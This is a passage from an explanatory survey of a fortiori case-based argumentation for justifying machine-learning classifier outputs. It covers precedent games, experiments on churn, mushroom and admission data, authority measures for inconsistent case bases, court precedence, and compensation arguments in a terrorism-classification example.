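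A Compensates move copies the focus case's values for everything in *x* and *y* into the precedent. Suppose PRO relies on the bribe alone. The rewritten *c₁* then has a bribe, no deception, the weaker security measures and a product that others could reverse-engineer. It keeps its 20 outsiders and the information that was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff still wins. *F₁* is at least as strong for the plaintiff on every dimension, so this imaginary precedent would force the same outcome.

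If PRO relies on nothing, the rewritten precedent lacks even the bribe, so PRO claims that the plaintiff would have won with a still weaker case. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this rewriting is crude, because it no longer shows whether the bribe is meant to replace the deception or to outweigh some other difference. They see no way to refine it without more information about the field.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

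Peters and colleagues illustrate the dimension version with a phone company that wants to know which customers will churn, that is, leave for another provider. The first three features in their example favour staying, and an expensive plan favours leaving. The classifier predicts that Charlie, one of the customers, will stay.

| Customer | Received a gift | Attended an event | Website logins | Expensive plan | Outcome |
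|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | 3 | no | stayed |
| Bob | yes | no | 1 | yes | left |
| Charlie | no | yes | 3 | no | "stay" (predicted) |

The formal definitions give the following game:

1. PRO cites Alice, the only past customer who stayed.
2. OPP plays Worse with the gift, because Alice received one and Charlie did not. The two customers are otherwise identical.
3. PRO needs a value on which Charlie is better than Alice, and there is none. The only possible reply is an empty Compensates move, which claims that Alice would have stayed without the gift. This turns Alice's row into an exact copy of Charlie's.
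4. OPP can instead answer the opening move by citing Bob. Bob's relevant differences are the event, the logins and the plan, and Alice's only one is the gift, so the two precedents attack each other. PRO replies with the Transformed move, using the rewritten version of Alice's case.

The published figure shows a different game that does not match the table. In the figure, OPP objects that Charlie is worse than Alice on both the gift and the website logins, and PRO replies that his attendance at the event compensates. But in the table, Alice and Charlie each logged in three times, and both attended the event. PRO also plays Worse against Bob's case in the figure and then attacks OPP's Compensates move. The 2022 rules allow neither, because Worse applies only to precedents with the outcome PRO is defending, and no move can attack Compensates.

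If Charlie had logged in four times, PRO could have cited the extra login. As the table stands, the example shows the weakest kind of justification.

If the classifier had predicted that Charlie would leave, PRO would cite Bob. Three features make Charlie less likely to leave than Bob, but he received no gift, which makes him more likely to leave. PRO could then give a non-empty reply, that the missing gift makes up for the other three differences. But Charlie differs from Bob on all four features and from Alice on only one, so the empty reply defending "stay" is surely easier to believe. Whether a defence needs an empty move is therefore a poor guide to how good it is.

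### Turning three tables into case bases

Prakken and Ratsma chose three public data sets that they expected to be inconsistent to different degrees. Biology determines whether a mushroom is poisonous, so similar mushrooms should have similar labels. Phone customers' preferences vary widely, so their data should be the least consistent. University admissions should fall in between, since the people who decide them share some standards.

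| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each row describes | a mushroom | a phone customer | an applicant to a master's programme |
| Less common outcome | poisonous (48%) | left (27%) | refused (7.8%) |
| Rows | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |

They dropped one mushroom feature that had the same value in every row. The admission data give each applicant's chance of admission as a number, and they counted 0.5 or more as "admitted".

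Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that all three datasets seem to be largely synthetic. The phone company is fictional, the mushrooms are hypothetical samples, and the creator of the admission data describes entering values by hand "with no specific pattern". None of the three records real decisions of the kind the method is meant to justify.

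The game also needs a tendency for every feature. Prakken and Ratsma took these from the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of a table rise and fall together. If longer membership correlates with staying, for example, it counts in favour of staying. For a feature with several categories, such as a mushroom's odour, they ranked the categories by their individual correlations.

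This method considers one feature at a time. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, a purple colour makes a mushroom more likely to be edible only if the mushroom is large. A single ranking of colours cannot represent this dependence.

Van Woerkom and colleagues add that ranking categories by their correlation with the outcome misplaces rare ones. If the two outcomes are equally common, a category that covers 0.4% of the rows cannot have a correlation stronger than about 0.06 in either direction, even if it predicts the outcome perfectly. In the COMPAS data on American defendants, 28% of those recorded as Asian reoffended, compared with 40% of those recorded as Caucasian. But because Asian defendants make up only 0.4% of the data, the method ranks "Caucasian" as the category least prone to reoffending and puts "Asian" a little over halfway up the ranking.

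### Most wins need no argument

Each row served once as the focus case, with all the other rows as possible precedents. Prakken and Ratsma ran the experiments on the full data and on random selections of 500 mushrooms and 500 customers, to see how dataset size affects the results.

| | Mushroom, 500 | Mushroom, all | Churn, 500 | Churn, all | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent cases | 98.6% | 98.8% | 84.2% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
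| Trivial wins | 77.0% | 99.8% | 62.2% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Best precedents per case | 26 | 82 | 9 | 77 | 106 |
| Best precedents per case, without trivial wins | 40 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 6 |

A case is consistent if no other case forces the opposite of its recorded outcome. In the full Churn data, more than half of the customers fail this test. A fairly small number of exceptional customers cause most of the conflicts. A customer who left despite having every reason to stay conflicts with every customer who had fewer reasons to stay but stayed. Deleting 798 customers, or 11% of the total, would remove all the contradictions. In the other two data sets, it would take deleting 26 mushrooms and 16 applicants. Later work tries to handle contradictions without deleting cases.

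A win is trivial if PRO can cite a precedent that has no relevant differences from the focus case. OPP then cannot play Worse, but if the data are inconsistent about the focus case, OPP can still cite a counterexample that also has no relevant differences. PRO answers with a Transformed move that leaves the precedent unchanged. The players never discuss whether one feature makes up for another, although the game was designed for that discussion.

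More than nine in ten wins were trivial in each full data set because of how forcing works. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that adding cases to a case base never removes a forced outcome, since the precedent that forces it is still there. A new row can therefore add trivial wins for a given focus case but never remove them. The same is true of contradictions, which is why the share of consistent customers fell so far between 500 rows and 7,032.

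More data also makes the choice of precedent more arbitrary. When a win is trivial, all the rows that force the outcome tie for best precedent, and more data adds more of these rows. The average applicant had 106 best precedents in a file of 500, and the rules give no basis for choosing which one to show the user.

In the remaining cases, a new row can also reduce the number of best precedents, because it may be closer to the focus case than several old ones. The average number fell from 40 to 9 for mushrooms, although the 9 is based on only about 14 mushrooms. It rose from 14 to 19 for customers.

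With 500 rows from each data set, 115 mushrooms, 189 customers and 40 applicants had non-trivial wins. Prakken and Ratsma checked how often PRO had to fall back on an empty Compensates move. Every best precedent needed one in only one case, which is a customer in the paper's text but a mushroom in its table. They find this encouraging, but for 61 of the 115 mushrooms at least one best precedent needed an empty move. The test also accepted any better value as compensation, so a non-empty reply may be no more convincing than the claim that Charlie's missing gift outweighs everything that makes him likely to stay.

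### Does an easy win mean that the classifier is right?

A trivial win might still be useful as a sign that an output is correct. If a classifier is wrong, the precedents should support its output less often, and PRO should need more argument to defend it.

Prakken and Ratsma first looked at what happens if every focus case is given the opposite of its recorded outcome. PRO then wins trivially only when the precedents force an outcome that did not occur, so the share of trivial wins equals the share of inconsistent cases. In the full data this share is 1.2% for mushrooms, 20.2% for applicants and 51.6% for customers, in each case much lower than with the recorded outcomes.

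Real classifiers do not make mistakes at random, so the next test used actual predictions. Prakken and Ratsma compared six common kinds of classifier. They split each data set into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the other four.

They measured performance by the F1 score, as Cocarascu and colleagues did for AA-CBR. With *P* for the share of positive answers that are right and *R* for the share of actual positives found, its formula is

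F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They computed the F1 score for both labels and averaged the two, weighting each by how common the label is. Accuracy alone would be misleading for the admission data, where a program that predicts admission for everyone is right 92% of the time. Its weighted F1 score is only 0.88, because it never identifies a refused applicant.

Several classifiers labelled every mushroom correctly, which left no errors to study. Even a plain decision tree did so, although decision trees had done badly in the AA-CBR test on mushrooms, where they could use only the features an autoencoder had chosen. The best classifier for applicants, with a score of 0.964, was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The best for customers, with a score of 0.797, was logistic regression, which adds up the features with a fixed weight for each. People can read those weights,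 so the Churn test did not involve a black box in the usual sense.

| Share of trivial wins | Admission | Churn, 500 | Churn, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 95.1% | 75.6% | 96.9% |
| Incorrect predictions | 68.8% | 59.3% | 93.5% |

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 40 of 1,000 applicants, and a user treats every non-trivial win as a warning. At these rates, the user would get warnings for about 13 of the 40 wrong outputs and 47 of the 960 right ones. An output with a warning would be wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 25 overall. The warnings are useful, but they miss about two-thirds of the errors.

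On the full Churn data, the warning is nearly worthless. If the classifier misclassifies 200 of 1,000 customers, the user gets a warning for about 13 of those 200 and about 25 of the other 800. For almost every wrong output, the game shows an undisputed precedent, which a user could easily take as confirmation.

The contradictions in the data explain the failure. A wrong prediction is the opposite of what the customer did, so PRO can win trivially with it only if the customer's case is inconsistent. Many customers' cases are inconsistent, and the classifier does worse on them, with an F1 score of 0.722 compared with 0.891 on consistent cases.

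This suggests that a better warning would tell users when the precedents force both outcomes for a new customer. A program can check for this without knowing what the customer will do. Prakken and Ratsma recommend giving this warning, but they did not test whether it helps anyone catch errors.

### What a user would see

The paper rewrites three justifications in a form that a user might read. The first explains why the classifier calls a red mushroom with a fishy smell poisonous. The user sees this mushroom next to a poisonous one from the data, which matches it on 17 of the 21 features listed. The two differ in cap shape, cap surface, habitat and the colour of the upper stalk, but none of these differences makes the new mushroom less likely to be poisonous. The user also learns that every edible mushroom in the data differs from the new one in relevant ways.

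The second justification is for a customer who the classifier predicts will stay. This customer joined three months later than the precedent and has paid $21 less in total, which both count against staying. Other differences count in favor: he is a man, shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less a month and uses automatic bank transfers, whereas the precedent mails checks. The user has to decide whether these make up for the first two.

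It is hard to see how anyone would decide this. Being a man counts in favour of staying only because the two are correlated in the table. The differences also overlap, since the total a customer has paid presumably depends on the length of the membership and the monthly price, but the game treats all three as separate points.

The third is for a student the classifier predicts will be admitted. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the three students has research experience.

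| | New applicant | Precedent | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate entrance test | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| English test | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| University rating | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Statement of purpose | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Letters of recommendation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Undergraduate grades | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Outcome | "admitted" (predicted) | admitted | refused |

The precedent was admitted with no score better than the new applicant's, so it forces an admission, but the counterexample was refused despite being better on every score, so it forces a refusal. PRO wins trivially whichever outcome it defends. The contradiction is the most informative thing the program can report here, because the applicant learns from it that the past decisions do not settle the matter.

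Prakken and Ratsma propose several remedies for the problems in their results. When a win is trivial, a program could also show cases with the opposite outcome and their relevant differences, even though the game does not require it. In the mushroom example, it would show an edible mushroom and explain why it is a poor match. To choose among dozens of best precedents, the program needs another criterion or a finer measure of similarity, since the present one only checks whether one set of differences contains another. An autoencoder could reduce the number of features, as in the AA-CBR tests. Prakken and Ratsma leave open whether the method suits large data sets or only small collections of cases, which are common in law.

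### How much depends on the tendencies

In 2023, Peters and colleagues measured the same data again and got almost the same results for applicants, with an average of 105.7 best precedents. Their results for customers were quite different. They prepared the data in their own way, and in a test with 3,516 customers about 69% of wins were trivial. This is much closer to the 2022 result for 500 customers than to the one for 7,032.

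The largest change came from setting the tendencies differently. Van Woerkom and colleagues used the weights from a logistic regression, which takes all the features into account at once. A positive weight means that higher values favour the outcome, and a negative weight means that they count against it. They report how many cases have an outcome that no other case forces. All the others are trivial wins, so the shares of trivial wins follow from their counts:

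| | Churn | Admission | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial wins, tendencies from correlation | 82% | 92% | 99.7% |
| Trivial wins, tendencies from logistic regression | 14% | 82% | 99.7% |
| Consistent cases, tendencies from correlation | 59.2% | 80.2% | 98.8% |
| Consistent cases, tendencies from logistic regression | 95.6% | 91.2% | 100% |

In the customer data, the same 7,010 rows (with duplicates removed) went from mostly trivial wins to mostly non-trivial ones, so the size of a data set does not alone determine how often the players have something to argue about. The share of consistent mushrooms rose to 100%, which suggests that the few contradictions found in 2022 came from the tendencies rather than the mushroom data.

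Van Woerkom and colleagues take the higher consistency as a sign that logistic regression is the better method. This is plausible, but consistency also rises when fewer cases are comparable. Suppose long-standing customers have usually paid more in total. If both features favour staying, a long-standing customer will often be at least as strong as a newer one on both. If a regression instead treats higher total payments as favouring leaving, each customer is stronger on one feature and weaker on the other, so neither case can force the other's outcome or contradict it. A case base in which no two cases are comparable is perfectly consistent but forces nothing new. Trivial wins for customers fell from 82% to 14%, which shows that many comparisons disappeared but not how many of them were misleading.

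*An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, published in August 2026) reuses the customer and applicant data and takes its tendencies from logistic regression. Its game has to choose an outcome itself, so PRO can no longer win with an empty Compensates move. Under the new rule, PRO could not use Alice's case to show that Charlie will stay.

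## When precedents contradict each other or the training data are missing

In the full data on phone customers, precedents forced the wrong outcome for more than half of the rows. AF-CBA still lets PRO defend an output in such a case, but the defence then relies on past cases that support conflicting outcomes. Peters, Bex and Prakken find this unsatisfactory in a method meant to make a black box more transparent.

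Contradictions have several causes. Peters and colleagues mention that the people who label data make mistakes and disagree, that judges interpret the law differently, and that the table may leave out a fact that decided the case. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, give an example of the last problem from American court decisions on whether the police had grounds to detain a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. Some courts found enough suspicion when the only factor present was "vehicle contents suggest drugs", while others found too little when that factor and several more were present. According to the written opinions, the factor stood for strong signs in the first group, such as white powder on the driver, and for weak ones in the second, such as a faint smell. A dimension with two levels would probably remove this contradiction. But a better description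 of the facts would not help when a case is so close that the same judge might decide it differently on another day.

The 2022 experiments measured how many cases would have to be deleted to make the data consistent. An example with seven phone customers, adapted from Peters and colleagues, shows the effect of deletion. All seven received a gift, attended the event and had a cheap plan, so they differ only in their number of website logins, and more logins favour staying.

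| Customers | Website logins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | left |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | left |
| 6 | 2 | stayed |
| 7 | 15 | stayed |

Customers 4 and 5 contradict customer 6, so the three cases together force both outcomes for any new customer with two logins. Deleting customer 6 makes the case base consistent, but the program would then present "left" as undisputed for the new customer, although one of the three earlier customers with two logins stayed. Peters and colleagues object that deletion weakens the justifications and makes the method less transparent. The problem gets worse when analysts drop features to keep explanations short, because customers who differed only in a dropped column then look identical.

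### Counting the support for a precedent

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022), in *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, keep all the cases and measure how well the rest of the case base supports each one. They call this measure authoritativeness. It replaces the claim that cases like this one always have a certain outcome with the claim that they usually do. For a precedent *c* with outcome *s*, it uses two counts:

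- the agreement *n*ₐ(*c*) is the number of cases with outcome *s* that are at least as strong for *s* as *c*, including *c* itself;
- the disagreement *n*_d(*c*) is the number of cases with the opposite outcome that are at least as strong for *s* as *c*.

In a consistent case base, the disagreement is always zero. With *N* for the number of cases in the case base, Peters and colleagues try four formulas:

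- relative: *R* = *n*ₐ / (*n*ₐ + *n*_d)
- absolute: *A* = *n*ₐ / *N*
- product: *R* × *A*
- harmonic: (1 + *β*²) × *R* × *A* / (*β*² × *R* + *A*)

The number *β* sets how much *R* and *A* count relative to each other. They count equally when *β* = 1, and the harmonic formula then simplifies to 2*n*ₐ / (*n*ₐ + *n*_d + *N*). For the seven customers the results are:

| Customers | *n*ₐ | *n*_d | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic |
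|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The relative formula gives customer 7 full authority because there are no similar cases to contradict it. The absolute formula corrects this but doesn't account for disagreement between cases. The other two formulas account for both disagreement and the number of similar cases.

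Authority affects which precedents PRO may cite. The old rule excluded a precedent from the best precedents if another with the same outcome had a strict subset of its relevant differences. The new rule also requires the other precedent to have at least as much authority. Suppose the classifier predicts that a new customer with one login will leave. Customers 4 and 5 force this outcome. Customers 1, 2 and 3 do not, because they logged in less than the new customer, so the old rule excludes them. Under the relative formula, the new rule keeps them because their authority of 1.00 exceeds the 0.83 of customers 4 and 5, so PRO has five best precedents instead of two. Under the other three formulas, customers 4 and 5 have more authority, so there are still only two. The new rule can never shorten the list of best precedents, because it only adds a condition for exclusion.

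### Six data sets, with and without authority

In 2023 Peters and colleagues tested the four formulas on six data sets. Two, covering applicants and phone customers, came from the earlier tests. The other four covered US Supreme Court decisions (SCOTUS), attendance at medical appointments (No-shows), American defendants (COMPAS), and online payments, some of them fraudulent (Fraud). The researchers used each row in turn as the focus case. A contradictory forcing is a precedent that forces the opposite of the focus case's recorded outcome.

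| | Admission | Churn | SCOTUS | No-shows | COMPAS | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 500 | 7,032 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Deletions needed for consistency | 16 | 593 | 1,010 | 894 | 1,268 | 0 |
| Contradictory forcings, no authority | 496 | 19,484 | 62,600 | 333,584 | 492,176 | 0 |
| Contradictory forcings, harmonic | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best precedents per case, no authority | 106 | 34 | 29 | 236 | 284 | 63 |
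| Best precedents per case, relative | 112 | 84 | 345 | 556 | 480 | 63 |
| Best precedents per case, harmonic | 106 | 43 | 44 | 247 | 287 | 68 |

Without authority, the average COMPAS defendant had 82 precedents that forced the wrong outcome. The harmonic and product formulas removed all of them. The absolute formula left 256 in COMPAS and 262 in SCOTUS. The relative formula removed nearly all contradictions, but it multiplied the number of best precedents in SCOTUS by twelve, for the reason illustrated by the customer with one login. It changed nothing in the Fraud data, because that case base is consistent and every case in a consistent case base has a relative authority of 1. Peters and colleagues recommend the harmonic formula with *β* = 1. They call its effect on the number of best precedents limited, though the number rose by about half in SCOTUS.

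The published definitions do not explain why the contradictions disappear. No precedent can have fewer relevant differences than one that forces the outcome, so the new rule never excludes a forcing precedent. The number of deletions needed does not depend on the choice of best precedents, yet in COMPAS it also fell from 1,268 to zero. Peters and colleagues write that a precedent with weak backing should not force an outcome, so their program presumably takes authority into account when it checks for forcing, but the paper states no rule for this.

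The defendants' outcomes in the data have not changed, and a zero in the table means only that the program no longer counts their cases as contradictory. This hides conflicts that matter to people like the master's applicant, for whom past decisions supported both admission and refusal. A program could still show these conflicts by giving the counts, for example that five of the six customers with at most two logins left. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are of little use for judging how good an explanation is for its reader, and that they would need a user study to find out.

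### Letting reliable precedents outvote weak ones

The rule for best precedents compares only precedents with the same outcome, so it never compares customer 4's 0.77 with customer 6's 0.36. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray compare precedents with different outcomes and use the comparison to predict outcomes. Their data are 201 of the court decisions on drivers suspected of carrying drugs. Eighteen factors describe each case, and all of them favour suspicion. A precedent in which the court found suspicion therefore applies to a new case that has all the precedent's factors. A precedent in which the court found no suspicion applies to a new case that has no factors beyond the precedent's.

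They compare four ways of deciding when the applicable precedents conflict. The strict method gives an outcome only if all the precedents agree. The majority method chooses the outcome that most of them force. The other two estimate each precedent's reliability, which is how often the court reached the outcome that the precedent forces. Reliability is close to relative authority, but these methods also record how certain the estimate is. If every reliability value is equally likely at the start, a precedent followed in its only later case gets an estimate of 0.67, and one followed in all fifty of its later cases gets 0.98. The relative authority formula would give both 1.

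One of these two methods lets each precedent cast a vote that is right with the estimated probability. The new one, LOPA (log-odds precedent aggregator), multiplies odds. It first drops redundant precedents, such as one whose factors all appear in another applicable precedent for suspicion. If *K* precedents remain, the odds in favour of suspicion are

(*π*₀ / *δ*₀)^(1−*K*) × ∏ *θ*ᵢ / (1 − *θ*ᵢ) × ∏ (1 − *θ*ⱼ) / *θ*ⱼ,

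where *π*₀ and *δ*₀ are the shares of training cases with and without suspicion, the first product covers the reliabilities of the precedents for suspicion, and the second covers those against it. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common, three precedents for suspicion are each right 60% of the time, and one against it is right 90% of the time. A majority vote finds suspicion by three to one. LOPA gets odds of 1.5³ / 9 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%, and finds none. The actual program averages over many possible values of each reliability to allow for uncertainty. It also assumes that the remaining precedents are independent pieces of evidence, which is rarely quite true.

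In one real case, the driver was nervous, refused a search and gave inconsistent answers, and the court noted a further factor coded as "other". Courts had found suspicion in two precedents with some of these factors, and no suspicion in one with exactly the same four. The majority method predicts suspicion. LOPA drops one of the two precedents with suspicion as redundant, gives more weight to the precedent without suspicion, and correctly predicts that the court found no suspicion.

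The table gives averages over 30 random splits of the data. Each F1 score is the unweighted average of the scores for the two outcomes. In the last column, every unanswered case counts as "suspicion", the more common outcome.

| Method | Cases answered | F1, answered cases | F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Majority | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
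| LOPA | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With about 40 test cases in each split, the differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods. LOPA's clearer advantage is that it cites fewer precedents per decision, an average of 2.5 compared with 6.1 for the weighted vote.

For the strict method, the gap between 69% and 86% suggests that precedents conflict in about one case in six. Predictions are noticeably better where precedents do not conflict. This supports Prakken and Ratsma's recommendation, which they did not test, that a program should warn its user when precedents force both outcomes.

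### Case bases as classifiers

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) shows what a contradiction in the data means for any classifier that learns from them. It treats a case base as a kind of classifier that assigns each possible combination of factors to the plaintiff, the defendant or neither. Such a classifier is two-way monotone if it respects *a fortiori* reasoning, meaning that when it assigns a combination to one side, it also assigns to that side every combination that is at least as strong for that side.

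They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some two-way monotone classifier agrees with every case in it. For a consistent case base, we can build the classifier by giving each situation the outcome that the precedents force, and "neither" where they force none. No situation gets two outcomes, because the precedents forcing them would contradict each other. An inconsistent case base contains two contradictory cases, and a monotone classifier that agreed with both would have to give one situation both outcomes. The theorem is about factors, but the proof uses only the order of strength, so it also applies to dimensions. No two-way monotone classifier can agree with the bank about both Ali and Eli.

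The smallest number of deletions is therefore also the smallest number of training cases that a two-way monotone classifier can get wrong. For COMPAS, with the tendencies that Peters and colleagues used, this is 1,268 out of 6,000. Any classifier that matches more than 79% of those labels must make some decisions that violate *a fortiori* reasoning, and the game will have trouble justifying those decisions.

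The theorem also implies that linearly separable data are consistent under the right tendencies. Data are linearly separable if some rule can label every row correctly by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the tendencies match the signs of the weights, such a rule is two-way monotone, because a case at least as strong on every feature cannot have a worse sum. This may be why the mushroom data became fully consistent when van Woerkom and colleagues took the tendencies from a logistic regression.

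Precedents can be consistent even when no threshold on a weighted sum of factors separates the outcomes. Suppose a bank grants loans to one applicant with a steady job and a guarantor and to another with savings and a clean record. It refuses one with a steady job and savings and another with a guarantor and a clean record. All four factors favour granting, and no applicant has all the factors of another, so the decisions don't contradict each other. But each factor occurs once among the granted applications and once among the refused ones, so the two pairs have the same total weight. No threshold can therefore have both granted applications above it and both refused ones below it.

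A data set may be consistent only because few of its cases are comparable, so van Woerkom and colleagues also look for landmarks, which are cases whose outcome no other case forces. To find the landmarks and contradictions in a data set, they wrote the theory of precedent in formal logic and used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (2024) reports that relatively few cases in COMPAS are landmarks.

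Landmarks are the cases without a trivial win. If we count identical rows once, they force the outcomes of all other cases, because every other case follows from a weaker one with the same outcome, which either is a landmark or follows from a still weaker one. Only 0.3% of the mushrooms are landmarks, so a short list of precedents settles the rest. But 86% of the phone customers are landmarks when the tendencies come from logistic regression, so *a fortiori* reasoning suits that data set badly.

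If two cases contradict each other, the landmarks that force their outcomes also contradict each other. Among the seven customers, customers 4 and 5 have the weakest case for leaving, and customer 6 has the weakest case for staying. These three are the landmarks, and they are also the cases that conflict. A landmark may be a turning point on which many later cases rely, or just a customer who left for no visible reason. Its agreement and disagreement counts help distinguish the two.

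### How courts settle a conflict

Courts have rules for conflicting precedents that do not involve counting. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* extends the logic of Liu and colleagues with the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. Its main example uses a simplified version of the English civil courts. Six precedents, listed from oldest to newest, bear on a new case before the High Court:

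| Precedent | Court | Winner | Does it bind the High Court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | plaintiff | No, precedent 3 overruled it. |
| 2 | below the Supreme Court | plaintiff | Yes. |
| 3 | Supreme Court | defendant | Yes. |
| 4 | below the Supreme Court | plaintiff | No, the court ignored precedent 3. |
| 5 | County Court | defendant | No, the court ranks too low. |
| 6 | County Court | plaintiff | No, the court ranks too low. |

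The Supreme Court may depart from its own earlier decisions, so precedent 3 validly overruled precedent 1. The court that decided precedent 4 had no such power. Its decision was *per incuriam*, meaning that it disregarded a binding precedent, so it has no force. That leaves precedents 2 and 3, which conflict. The rule is then to follow the most recent decision of the highest court, so the defendant wins. A majority vote would have favoured the plaintiff by four to two.

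These exceptions can cancel each other, much as one argument can defend another in Dung's theory. If a decision that overruled a precedent turns out to be *per incuriam*, the precedent regains its force. The program must therefore trace the chain of earlier decisions to determine which ones bind. Two decisions by the highest court can still tie if they came out at about the same time, which leaves both outcomes possible. The work is theoretical and includes no test on real decisions.

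Rank and date give a reason to prefer one precedent, whereas authority measures only how many other cases agree with it. Morello and Ciabattoni suspect that many contradictions in their data come from differences in practice between jurisdictions, which their methods cannot account for because they treat all courts alike. Peters and colleagues also suggest ranking precedents by court in future work. In ordinary training data, the nearest equivalents of rank and date would be things like a senior officer's review of a junior officer's decision or a change in the bank's lending policy, but a table of incomes and debts seldom records either.

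### The classifier's own outputs as precedents

Every method so far has needed labelled past cases, which the people who use a classifier often cannot get. A company that keeps its model secret usually keeps the training data secret too, and the data behind an old model may no longer exist. Peters and colleagues have also come across employees who could use a classifier but, for privacy reasons, could not see its training data.

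When the training data are missing, Peters and colleagues build the case base from the classifier's earlier outputs. Whenever the classifier labels a new case, the program adds the case and its label to the case base, so it can serve as a precedent in later disputes. The method needs only a few earlier outputs of each kind to start.

They tested this on the phone customers. They trained a classifier on half of the 7,032 rows, and its accuracy averaged 77%. The program then had the classifier label the other 3,516 customers one by one and added each to the case base. They did this three times with different random halves. With the customers' real outcomes, a case base of this size contained about 4,900 contradictory forcings, and making it consistent would have taken about 240 deletions. With the classifier's labels, both numbers were lower even without authority. The number of best precedents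 and the share of trivial wins changed little.

Peters and colleagues had expected fewer contradictions because a classifier tends to give the ordinary label to the exceptional customers who cause most of them. Liu and colleagues prove that if a classifier is two-way monotone, its outputs never contradict each other, however often they are wrong. Consistent outputs are therefore evidence of a classifier's regularity but not of its accuracy.

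With the classifier at 77% accuracy, about 800 of the 3,516 precedents have the wrong label. PRO may therefore be able to justify a new mistake by citing an earlier one of the same kind. With the original training data, it would have to justify that mistake using cases labelled by people, presumably mostly correctly. Peters and colleagues find it hard to say which is better. They see some advantage in the classifier's own labels, because these bring the justification closer to the model that made the decision; training labels show only what the classifier was supposed to learn.

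When the training data are missing, whether a classifier's own earlier outputs can serve as precedents seems to depend on what the user wants to know. A user needs those outputs to check whether the model treats similar people alike, but contesting a decision requires an independent standard, which the classifier's past behaviour cannot provide. If the Dutch tax authorities had justified their fraud flags in this way, the families they had already flagged would have been the precedents for flagging others. Peters and colleagues insist that users must always know when the precedents are the classifier's own outputs.

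## Giving reasons why one difference outweighs another: the terrorism database

Whichever cases serve as precedents, AF-CBA lets PRO claim that one difference makes up for another without giving a reason. The set *sc* only lists the claims that somebody has accepted. A phone customer who doubts that a lower monthly bill makes up for a shorter membership will find no support for that claim in the justification.

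Peters, Bex and Prakken's 2024 workshop paper, *Arguments Based on Domain Rules in Prediction Justifications*, replaces this list with a second argumentation framework, whose arguments are about whether one feature can make up for another. Their *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (2025) adds a method for finding such arguments in data. Peters works for the Dutch police, and the examples come from counter-terrorism. Officials may want a classifier to judge quickly whether a violent incident was an act of terrorism. Such incidents have few precedents, so much depends on what experts know.

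### From a preference to a compensation

In the main example, the classifier has labelled an incident as terrorism, and PRO cites an earlier terrorist incident. More casualties count towards terrorism, while a sophisticated weapon counts against it because it suggests a targeted assassination.

| | Precedent | Focus case | For "terrorism", the focus case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 5 | 10 | better |
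| Weapon sophistication | low | high | worse |
| Outcome | terrorism | "terrorism" (predicted) | |

OPP objects that the weapon was more sophisticated than in the precedent, and PRO wants to reply that the higher number of casualties makes up for this. The new framework builds its arguments from argument schemes, as Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson did for CATO. The compensation scheme has three premises:

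1. The focus case is worse than the precedent on the features in *D*_w.
2. The focus case is better than the precedent on the features in *D*_b.
3. The features in *D*_b matter more than those in *D*_w, written *D*_w ≺ *D*_b.

Therefore, the focus case's values for *D*_b compensate for its values for *D*_w.

PRO needs the preference {weapon} ≺ {casualties}, with the more important feature on the right. Both papers reverse the sign in some examples, including their diagram of exceptions, but the definition and surrounding text make the intended direction clear.

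Both players know the facts of both cases, so they cannot dispute the first two premises. The scheme is also strict, meaning that anyone who accepts all three premises must accept the conclusion. The players can therefore disagree only about the third premise, the preference.

A second scheme supplies the preference: if certain conditions hold in the focus case, then *D*_w ≺ *D*_b. Peters and colleagues leave the form of the conditions open and give several examples:

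| Condition in the focus case | Preference | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| casualties ≥ 4 | {weapon} ≺ {casualties} | A few casualties are not enough to make up for an unusual weapon. |
| casualties + wounded ≥ 10 | {weapon} ≺ {casualties, wounded} | The number of victims matters, but not how many of them died. |
| 0.3 × casualties + 0.7 × public fear ≥ 10 | {weapon} ≺ {casualties, public fear} | Terrorists want to spread fear, so a bomb that kills few people may still be terrorism. |
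| year = 1969 and location = Belfast | {casualties, weapon} ≺ {wounded} | Different features may matter during the Troubles in Northern Ireland. |

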